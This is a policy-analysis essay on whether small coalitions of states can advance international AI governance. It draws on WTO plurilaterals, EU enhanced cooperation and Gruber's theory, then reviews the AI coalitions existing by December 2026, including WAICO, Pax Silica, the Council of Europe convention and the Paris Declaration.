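The major powers could stay outside the landmine ban without losing much. Small and poor countries can seldom do the same when a coalition includes their main trading partners. Premise 5 is that starting small does not cause more harm than it prevents. Much of the possible harm would fall on these countries and on the universal bodies where they have a vote.

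### Joining because the old situation is gone

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a state may freely join an institution without expecting to gain from it. Some founders have what he calls "go-it-alone power", meaning that they would benefit from cooperating even if other states stayed out. Once they go ahead, the others can no longer keep things as they were.

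Suppose three countries each start with a payoff of 10. Two of them form a club that raises their payoffs to 14, while the third country's payoff falls to 6 because trade and investment move to the members. The third country would get 8 by joining, so it will join voluntarily, although it would have preferred that the club had never formed.

Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In his account, Mexico's government would have preferred the situation before the United States and Canada made a free-trade agreement in the late 1980s, but once Canada had better access to the American market, Mexico risked losing investment if it stayed out. Nordhaus's climate club puts South Africa in a similar position, often leaving it worse off than it would be with no club.

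The best reply is that Gruber compares the latecomer's position with its past position, whereas premise 5 requires a comparison with what would have happened without the coalition. If the third country's payoff was going to fall to 5 anyway, the coalition has helped it. This matters for AI because companies will keep releasing new systems whether or not governments agree on rules, and a small country with no vote in an AI coalition has no vote in those companies' decisions either.

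Gruber's argument also applies only where the founders can do well alone. A coalition of middle powers has little of this go-it-alone power over the United States or China, but it may have a good deal over smaller countries, for example if it closes its markets to AI products that have not passed its tests. Richard Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions but disputes his explanation of why those institutions have grown in number and strength. Go-it-alone power can explain why some members joined without being the main reason institutions spread.

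### Which states have taken part in AI rules

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined which countries were party to seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries were party to all seven, and 118 were party to none.

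| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The figure of seven follows from the choice of sample, which included a G7 statement that only the G7's seven members could be party to. The figure of 118 is more informative because it counts the countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives, but it still somewhat overstates the exclusion. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and some countries could have endorsed the OECD principles but did not.

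Since then, every state has gained a seat in at least one discussion. In July 2026 the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, which Tanner and colleagues describe as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. But the Advisory Body had proposed such a dialogue to share good practice and discuss incidents and scientific findings, not to write binding rules. A country can therefore take part in the dialogue and have no say in a text that a smaller group drafts elsewhere.

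### The veto at the World Trade Organization

A coalition may also weaken the universal body by diverting the attention of its most active members. WTO members have argued about this since 2017, when groups of them began negotiating new rules among themselves.

India and South Africa's *The Legal Status of 'Joint Statement Initiatives' and Their Negotiated Outcomes* (2021) centers on the WTO's rule that plurilateral agreements can be added to its rulebook only by consensus. The two governments accept that the Information Technology Agreement was lawful, because its members changed only their own tariff commitments. But they argue that new rules need every WTO member's consent. Otherwise, any group could bring any subject into the WTO, use up staff and money meant for negotiations among all members, and push aside difficult subjects such as agriculture. A poor country would have to either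 stay out of the talks or join ones that do not suit its needs, which is close to Gruber's argument.

India (2021) also recalled the optional trade codes of the 1970s, which left governments unsure which obligations applied to which country. *"Joint Statement Initiatives" and Progress in the WTO System* (2021), from the University of Adelaide, replies that trade rules have historically advanced through such deals. The WTO's last general round of negotiations, begun in 2001, had also stalled long before the groups of 2017 formed, which weakens India and South Africa's case. The deadlock helped to cause the smaller talks, though they may since have made it easier to tolerate.

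The longest dispute concerns the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, whose members would publish their rules on foreign investment and simplify their procedures. The agreement does not open markets or let investors sue governments, and poor countries can delay particular duties until they receive technical help. Seventy WTO members began work on it in December 2017 and finished the text in November 2023, and the group had grown to 128 by February 2026, according to Jose's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*.

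India and South Africa formally objected to the investment facilitation agreement at the WTO's 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi (Uppal and Farge, *India, South Africa block major investment deal at WTO talks*). South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, and Türkiye dropped its own in the opening session of the next conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026. India alone then blocked the agreement, which had 131 supporters, 94 of them developing countries, by Sauvant and Aggarwal's count (*Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, 2026). The Indian minister, Piyush Goyal, said that members should first agree on legal safeguards for all plurilateral agreements (Outlook India, *India Opposes China-Led IFD Pact's Entry into WTO Framework*).

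India circulated its principles for such safeguards on 16 September 2026. A few days earlier, the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes India and China, endorsed finding "appropriate pathways" to bring plurilateral initiatives into WTO law. Experts disagree about whether India is changing its position or only its tone, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026).

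Most developing countries support the agreement, so this veto is hard to present as a defence of them. Two-thirds of the members of the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states take part in it, although the group has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements in general, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up…* (2026). Supporters say the reforms would benefit investors from every WTO member, so a country would lose little by staying out. Most participants therefore probably joined because they expected to gain, from technical help or a better reputation with investors, and not because others had joined, as Gruber might say. Some, though, may have feared looking worse than their neighbours.

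The evidence that small groups weakened the WTO is also mixed. The Yaoundé conference failed to adopt a reform plan, but IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* attributes the failure to a dispute among the whole membership over customs duties on digital trade. The worry about overstretched diplomats is better founded. In October 2026 several small delegations complained of too many meetings on WTO reform, as Trade β Blog reported in *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Those meetings were open to every member, so small states were struggling to keep up even before they had to follow separate talks.

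A veto can also drive a group to act outside the universal body. In Yaoundé, 66 WTO members announced that they would bring their agreement on electronic commerce into force under interim arrangements, while still hoping to add it to the WTO's rules. By July the United States and Brazil had joined India and Pakistan in questioning its status, and Singapore and China had defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States objected that the WTO's director-general had no authority even to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps a treaty's documents. The European Union disagreed. The objectors kept the agreement out of the WTO's rules by withholding consent, but they also gave up a chance to bargain over its terms.

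### An appeal system for the willing

At the WTO, a coalition also took over a task that the universal body could no longer perform. The WTO's Appellate Body used to hear appeals in trade disputes, but the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case. A government that lost a dispute could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void".

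Sixteen WTO members, including the European Union, promoted a substitute in March 2020, according to *The Multi-party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. WTO rules already let the two sides in a dispute agree to arbitration, so the participants could promise to use it for appeals in disputes with each other without anyone else's consent. Counting the European Union as one, the group had grown to 34 by March 2026, when it issued a joint statement, *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). Its members included China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India.

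The participants say their priority is still to restore a system for all members, and they invite others to join in the meantime. They may have less reason to make concessions to restore it now that they have a working system of their own. But they can hardly be blamed for the old system's collapse, because the United States had disabled it before they began. The arrangement's main weakness is that it covers only its participants. If one of them wins a case against the United States, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to a body that can no longer hear the appeal.

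In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) hope the MPIA will eventually serve every WTO member. They also conclude that many ideas in the WTO-wide reform talks would weaken appeals. Merging a coalition into the universal body too early could therefore lower the coalition's standards.

The interim arrangement among some WTO members is good evidence that a small group can preserve a universal institution's work, but AI has no comparable institution to preserve. The arrangement could use rules that every WTO member had already accepted, whereas an AI coalition would have to write most of its own.

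### Rival groups and the choice of forum

When several bodies deal with the same subject, a government can take a matter to whichever one is most likely to give it the answer it wants. This is called forum shopping. Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that powerful states deliberately keep international law divided among many bodies, and that this helps them in three ways:

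- Narrow agreements stop weak states from combining subjects to gain bargaining power. A country with cobalt mines but no AI industry has little to offer in talks about model testing, but it could ask for computing power in talks that also covered minerals.
- Overlapping bodies with unclear boundaries are expensive to merge or put in order later.
- The result looks like an accident, so no state has to take responsibility for its faults.

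Benvenisti and Downs list strategies that include making agreements at one-off or infrequent meetings and threatening to switch to another body. The AI summits held since 2023 fit the description of infrequent meetings fairly well, whatever their hosts intended.

Competition for members can also weaken rules, especially when countries must choose one coalition. Suppose one coalition offers a country market access worth 30 and requires safety tests that cost it 10, while a rival offers access worth 25 with tests that cost 2. The country gains 20 from the strict coalition and 23 from the lax one. If it can join only one, it will choose the lax one, and the strict coalition will have to cut the cost of its tests below 7 to attract it. If it can sell in both markets by passing both sets of tests, it gains 43 and has no reason to avoid the strict ones.

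One coalition can provoke another, as when Britain and six other countries responded to the European Economic Community by forming a free-trade association. In AI, the United States and China already lead separate groups. Their rivalry is older than these groups, so a new coalition would be responsible only for the division it added. A group of middle powers that both countries could tolerate would probably add less division than a group that either saw as the other's ally.

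Some scholars think having many bodies is an advantage. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that decentralised efforts suit a complex and fast-changing technology, and that it is too early to consolidate them. Weaker states can also benefit from changing forums. Helfer's *Regime Shifting* describes how developing countries that disliked the WTO's patent rules took the subject to bodies on biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where they helped produce new principles and rules. Benvenisti and Downs could reply that following four sets of negotiations is easier for a state with many diplomats, but Helfer's case shows that dividing a subject among several bodies does not always favour powerful states.

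There is some evidence that international bodies are converging in their priorities for AI. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from bodies as different as NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Their priorities had converged on subjects such as accountability, data protection and security, although their methods differed. Turbov proposes that governments accept each other's rules where these give equivalent protection.

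That approach could let companies satisfy several coalitions without repeating every test. But a government can agree that AI should be accountable without giving up much, and similar priorities in policy documents do not show that rival coalitions would set equally strict limits. Someone would also have to judge whether two different tests of a dangerous model were equivalent, and forum shopping could return at that stage.

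### How a coalition can protect outsiders

The European Union has long let some members go ahead of others. In June 1985 France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed at Schengen to abolish checks at their shared borders. The other five members of the European Communities did not take part, so the group made the agreement outside Community law. The group ended the checks in 1995, after Spain and Portugal had joined, and the Treaty of Amsterdam brought the Schengen rules into EU law in 1999. By January 2025 the area covered 29 countries, four of them outside the EU.

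Schengen shows that a universal body can absorb a coalition's work, at least when "universal" means all the members of a regional union. It also supports Gruber's argument. Britain and Ireland were already EU members when the EU absorbed the rules, so they could use their vetoes to obtain exemptions. Countries that joined the EU later had to accept the rules in full. Norway and Iceland, which belong to the Schengen area but not the EU, can discuss new rules but not vote on them.

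The Treaty of Amsterdam also created a procedure, now called enhanced cooperation, for groups that want to go ahead within EU law. It contains most of the protections that scholars and diplomats recommend for outsiders:

- At least nine states must take part, and only after the EU's governments have concluded that the whole Union cannot reach the goal within a reasonable time.
- On most subjects, a qualified majority of governments can authorise the group, so a single opponent has no veto.
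- Any other member can join later if it meets the conditions.
- All members can take part in the discussions, but only participants vote.
- The rules bind only participants, must respect the rights of the others and must not distort trade between them. Future EU members do not have to accept them.

In 2011, 25 states used this procedure to create a single European patent after Spain and Italy objected to the choice of languages. The two countries argued in court that the others were evading their veto, and lost in 2013. Italy joined the patent system in 2015. Under the same procedure, eleven states received permission in 2013 to work on a common tax on financial transactions, but they never agreed on one.

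Under a similar procedure, the 131 supporters of the investment agreement, nearly four-fifths of the WTO's members, could probably have gone ahead within the organisation. But the EU also has a court that can stop a group from harming the other members. No global AI body has such a court or the power to authorise a coalition, so the founders of an AI coalition would have to write these protections into their own treaty.

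Open accession may let in a state that wants to obstruct the coalition, particularly if decisions are made by consensus. The founders can reduce that risk by publishing entry conditions based on conduct, such as allowing outside tests of frontier models, and by requiring more than a simple majority to relax the rules.

Equal treatment of outsiders is the hardest to combine with premise 4, since a benefit that everyone receives gives nobody a reason to join. The investment agreement can offer it because its members lose little when others benefit from simpler procedures. An AI coalition could apply the same safety tests to foreign and domestic companies and share warnings about dangerous models with every state, while reserving computing power or advanced chips for its members.

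A coalition could more easily give non-members a voice than a vote. It could publish its draft rules, answer comments from outside governments and pay for poor countries to attend its meetings. This would not satisfy a state that wants a vote, but it could reveal problems before the rules took effect, such as a test that works badly in languages the founders do not speak. The coalition could also promise to transfer its work to the UN later, but that promise would mean little unless the UN could accept the work without giving every member a veto over it.

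### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies, set out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, raises many of these problems. Democracies would restrict their adversaries' access to chips and use the resulting lead to protect themselves. They would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, an offer Amodei compared to Eisenhower's plan to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Eventually, even their rivals might do better by accepting the terms than by holding out. In Gruber's terms, the coalition would build go-it-alone power and then use it.

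Supporters of the plan argue that rivals will not agree to strict rules now, and that an authoritarian government with the best AI could threaten everyone else. A secure lead might also give democracies time to test their systems carefully. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2024 that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than humans, so the winner of a race to build it might lose control of it.

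In June 2026 Amodei also proposed domestic regulation. Independent assessors would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and governments could block those that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, welcomes this but thinks the international half of the plan fails on verification and legitimacy. Ryan argues that inspectors need access to wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust. Ryan also argues that states that have to follow the rules should have some part in writing them, and that developing countries appear in the plan only as recipients of benefits.

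Ryan's point about verification is strong for China and weaker elsewhere. A coalition that included the United States could in principle inspect nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, if the American government allowed it. His point about legitimacy applies more widely. He adds that democracies weaken their claim to authority when they design rules to exclude others.

Ryan prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. But the nuclear agency attracted rivals by asking little of them at first, and its powers took decades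 to grow. The General Assembly could start talks by majority vote, but it could not make the United States or China admit inspectors. Ryan himself recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, after years of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start work on verification early.

Amodei's plan is more likely to create a rival bloc. Restricting chips gives China a stronger reason to build its own and, once it has enough, to supply the countries the coalition turns away. Choosing members by their form of government adds to this risk, because China could accept every safety rule and still not qualify.

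The founders could separate the two purposes. Any government that accepted testing and inspection could join a safety agreement, while democracies shared their most advanced chips only with each other. That would answer much of Ryan's criticism, but it would make the safety agreement less attractive to China, which would have to open its laboratories to inspectors without getting the chips it wants most.

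## The coalitions formed on AI by December 2026

Governments have formed coalitions on AI, but as of December 2026 no agreement opens American or Chinese AI laboratories to foreign inspectors. The coalitions require much less of their members. One is planned as an organisation with a treaty and a headquarters, while others are little more than a signed text. The UN also runs two AI bodies for all its members.

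### The UN track and the American position

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel in August 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel has a three-year remit and that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly extends that mandate, the only AI forum with a seat for all 193 member states will end after two sessions.

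The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Their next annual report will inform the New York session and could give states a shared account of the risks, but nobody has the job of turning that account into a draft treaty.

Before the first session in Geneva, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that offers training and technology may therefore recruit governments more easily than one that offers safety rules.

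The United States took part in Geneva at working level and gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth. It was blunter on 23 September, when France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both asked for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

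American domestic policy is similar. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, so the United States is unlikely to let an international body license American companies.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals to the Security Council included narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be an alternative to starting with a few states, with the advantage of including both major AI powers. But the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop these weapons by any method, so the ban would require little more of them. Amodei's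 other two proposals, for verifying what states do with frontier AI and for common tests of models, would require much more.

The American position effectively closes the Security Council as a route to binding rules, because the United States can veto its decisions. The General Assembly remains open, since it decides by vote with no veto. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Even the landmine ban, whose supporters went ahead without the major powers, took fourteen months from Lloyd Axworthy's speech to the signing. A framework that was not a treaty could be quicker, but it would not be binding.

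### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention requires parties to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, especially when public authorities use them. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Most research and development before a system's release is also exempt. The convention could change how a police force uses face recognition, but it would do little about the training of a dangerous model.

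The convention is not in force, although some websites describe it as such. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification.

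Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the next month. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

The EU joined as a single party, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. The three necessary ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 19 Council of Europe states outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The threshold is low and gives no single state a veto, yet the signatories have not met it in more than two years. A low threshold does little to speed up a treaty if governments feel no urgency. The landmine ban needed 40 ratifications and still entered into force fifteen months after the signing ceremony.

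Ratifying the convention may also change little. Each party decides whether to apply its duties to private companies or to deal with those companies through other suitable measures. Norway chose to apply the duties, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted two years earlier. It has since postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. In this respect, the convention resembles the undemanding treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

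Once the convention is in force, its parties will report to a conference of all the parties, with the Council of Europe's staff as its secretariat. The conference will have no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. Poirier and Hoffman found no measurable benefit from reporting alone in human rights treaties, so there is little reason to expect much from reporting under this one.

States outside Europe that helped draft the convention could sign it from the start, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have done so. Other states can accede only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees. China took no part in the drafting, so a single party could keep it out. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and without ratification the signature commits the present administration to very little.

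### China's cooperation organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

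Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026), bringing the total to 37. Signing then slowed, and by 9 November only one more country had joined, making 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

China was the first to ratify. Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Twelve days later, Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russia's government had also accepted it. The Russian decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary.

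WAICO was not yet operating in November, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of preparing the organisation and turning it into a working body. The agreement contains rules on structure, decisions and membership, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), but neither the Chinese nor the Russian announcements give the voting rule or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force.

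These details will determine how much say the smaller members have. Under a consensus rule, Togo could block a decision as easily as China. Under majority voting, the many developing countries could outvote China if they voted together. If votes depended on financial contributions, China would probably control the organisation. The announcements don't mention a budget either, although a host government often pays much of the cost of a new headquarters.

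WAICO's first priority is to help countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body that includes Russia, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. None of these tasks involves limits on frontier AI, and CCTV News assures prospective members that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

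This offer fits what governments asked for before the Geneva dialogue. It also resembles the early International Atomic Energy Agency, which attracted states with help for nuclear power and asked little in return. But the open models that China promotes, unlike uranium, are available for anyone to download, so they give nobody a reason to join. Training places, joint projects or cheap access to Chinese computing power would be better incentives, if only members received them.

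WAICO is more representative than most other AI coalitions. Many of its members come from Africa and Asia, where the UN's advisory body had found that most countries were absent from earlier initiatives. Those members helped found the organisation instead of joining one with established rules. It is less clear how much they shaped the agreement, since China proposed the organisation and hosts it.

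China presents WAICO as open to all and objects to exclusive groups. At the Security Council its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique". Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of an ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Both descriptions can be true, because an organisation can admit everyone and still give China a place to promote standards that suit its companies.

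### Pax Silica

The United States rejects new global structures but has started its own coalition. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, ten more partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and the EU, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than twelve affiliate countries also took part.

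Countries join by signing the declaration, which costs them little. The United States provides the money. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The department plans a digital platform to record the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment and verify the companies that handle them, so that shipments clear customs faster. Panama's ports will test it first.

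Pax Silica includes the countries a coalition would need to restrict advanced chips. The United States, the Netherlands and South Korea have signed, and Taiwan has at least endorsed the principles. On membership alone, Pax Silica meets premise 2 better than any other AI coalition.

Pax Silica's membership may suit a safety coalition, but its members have not agreed to restrict anything for the sake of safety. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Turning Pax Silica into a safety coalition would require a change of purpose that the American government opposes. A record of where chips come from and who handles them could help to enforce export controls, but the plan is to use it to speed up trade.

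### A testing network and a partnership that merged

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members dropped "safety" from the name a year later. The network has no treaty, and each member pays for its own institute.

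The network's members have jointly tested models, including in several languages, and compared their methods. One exercise covered AI agents, which are harder to test because they carry out many steps on their own. This work is close to the best-effort rule, so the absence of China or India does not make a test worse. The network includes the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, but China would have to take part for the network's tests to become a common standard.

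The network can be no stronger than its national institutes. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with leading developers. But the June executive order gave the Treasury and two security agencies the lead on early access to frontier models, and left the institute that houses the centre with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new access will be connected to the centre's evaluations. No treaty requires the United States to keep sharing results with the network.

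One AI coalition, the Global Partnership on AI, has already lost its independence. It grew out of a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The partnership began in June 2020 with fifteen members, including the EU. The United States hesitated because it feared excessive regulation, then joined to counter China's influence. Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer, argued for joining on those grounds.

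The Global Partnership's experts wrote reports on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work, with help from research centres in Montreal and Paris. Members did not have to act on their advice. By 2024 the partnership had 29 members, most of them also in the OECD. The OECD provided the partnership's secretariat and had its own programme on AI policy. That July, the two merged their AI work in a partnership of 44 countries, which kept the Global Partnership's name but now works within the OECD.

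The Global Partnership lasted only four years as an independent body before its merger. It gained members but never took on a task that the OECD could not do. Its case suggests that a new AI coalition should be clear about what it adds to existing bodies, especially if it has much the same members. The testing network is in a better position because its members have the technical staff to do work that most international organisations cannot.

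### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal for stronger control of frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are absent, and France and the United Kingdom were absent when the call was published.

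The signatories want companies to accept compulsory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They call on UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

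That last request is the boldest in any of these texts, but it asks all UN members only to "explore" the idea and does not commit the signatories to found the institution themselves. The call is best understood as a coalition's request for a universal body rather than an offer to start with a small one. Its signatories could put the proposal to a vote in the General Assembly, where 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in October. They could also begin among themselves, but they would have at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The call has no budget or joint staff, and other leaders can join by endorsing it.

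Seven weeks later, France hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies that produced a more detailed text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the nine states and nine companies that signed it on 9 November. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

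The technology site The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies. Some governments may have added their names after reporters saw a first list, although that would not explain the extra company. The Dutch list is safer to use because it comes from a signatory and names every signer.

The Paris signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of tests. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keeping the ability to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers.

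These commitments are more specific than those in most AI declarations, but the text weakens several of them. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories commit to sharing information on incidents and see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements, but leave open whether to create a new cooperation mechanism. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none. The text includes no deadlines, penalties or funds.

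The declaration is almost certainly not a treaty. The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, and companies signed this text alongside presidents and prime ministers. It also has no clauses on ratification, entry into force, accession or withdrawal. If OpenAI refused an evaluator next year, Norway could complain publicly but would have no treaty claim.

The companies' signatures are still the most useful part of the declaration. A coalition without the American government depends on developers for access to closed models, and two of the leading developers have now promised it, at least with qualifications. Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer did not sign. The signatories compete with these companies, so they have the same reason as rival states to avoid promises that would slow them down. This may be why the wording on independent evaluation is so cautious.

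Only five of the 20 states behind the September call signed in Paris, and the proposal for a new institution did not reappear there. The Paris text cites the call among its foundations and gives the existing testing network a role in making results comparable. This is modest progress, since it relies on a network that already works. Other declarations have faded quickly. G7 officials updated the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, in May 2026, but the texts their leaders issued a month later did not mention it.

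### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that controlling AI would be central to the agenda and that Britain wanted a single set of global standards for developing it safely.

The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Unlike the group that signed in Paris, it includes both the United States and China, the critical participants for an agreement on frontier AI. It is also small enough for leaders to bargain in person. In 2019 its members accepted general AI principles based on the OECD's.

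The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. It works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a text there as they could at the UN. Britain would do best to ask for something the American government already does at home. Kratsios objected to new governance structures, but common testing methods would not require any. Since both countries already work on such methods, an agreement to compare tests looks possible. A limit on what companies may build looks very unlikely while both governments hold their present positions.

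A G20 presidency also lasts only a year. Britain can decide what the group discusses in 2027, but another body will have to maintain whatever it achieves if the next chair has different priorities.

### Which of them are institutions

The Institute for Law & AI uses "institution" so broadly that the term includes the G7. A stricter test would require a body to have a continuing task and people to carry it out between meetings.

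| Coalition | Members | Legal force | Main powers | Money | Terms of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, including the EU and the United States | Binding treaty, not yet in force | A conference of parties will review reports | Council of Europe provides the secretariat | States outside the drafting need every party's consent |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Treaty, with the number of ratifications needed unannounced | Training, joint research and standards | No budget announced | Open invitation, with detailed terms unannounced |
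| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Non-binding | Joint work on supply chains | Up to $150 million from the United States | Sign the declaration |
| International Network | 10 founding members, including the United States | Non-binding | Joint tests and shared methods | Each member funds its own institute | Existing members agree |
| Global Partnership on AI, before its merger | 15 founding members, later 29 | Non-binding | Expert reports | Canada and France paid for the main research centres | Accept OECD principles and win members' approval |
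| September call | 20 states and the Commission's president | Non-binding | None | None | Endorse the text |
| Paris Declaration | 9 states and 9 companies | Non-binding | Plans for common evaluation and shared alerts | None promised | No procedure in the text |

WAICO comes closest to a new institution. It has a treaty, a headquarters and a list of tasks, but it has not opened yet. The Council of Europe's convention will create a small institution if enough states ratify it, but only one party has committed so far.

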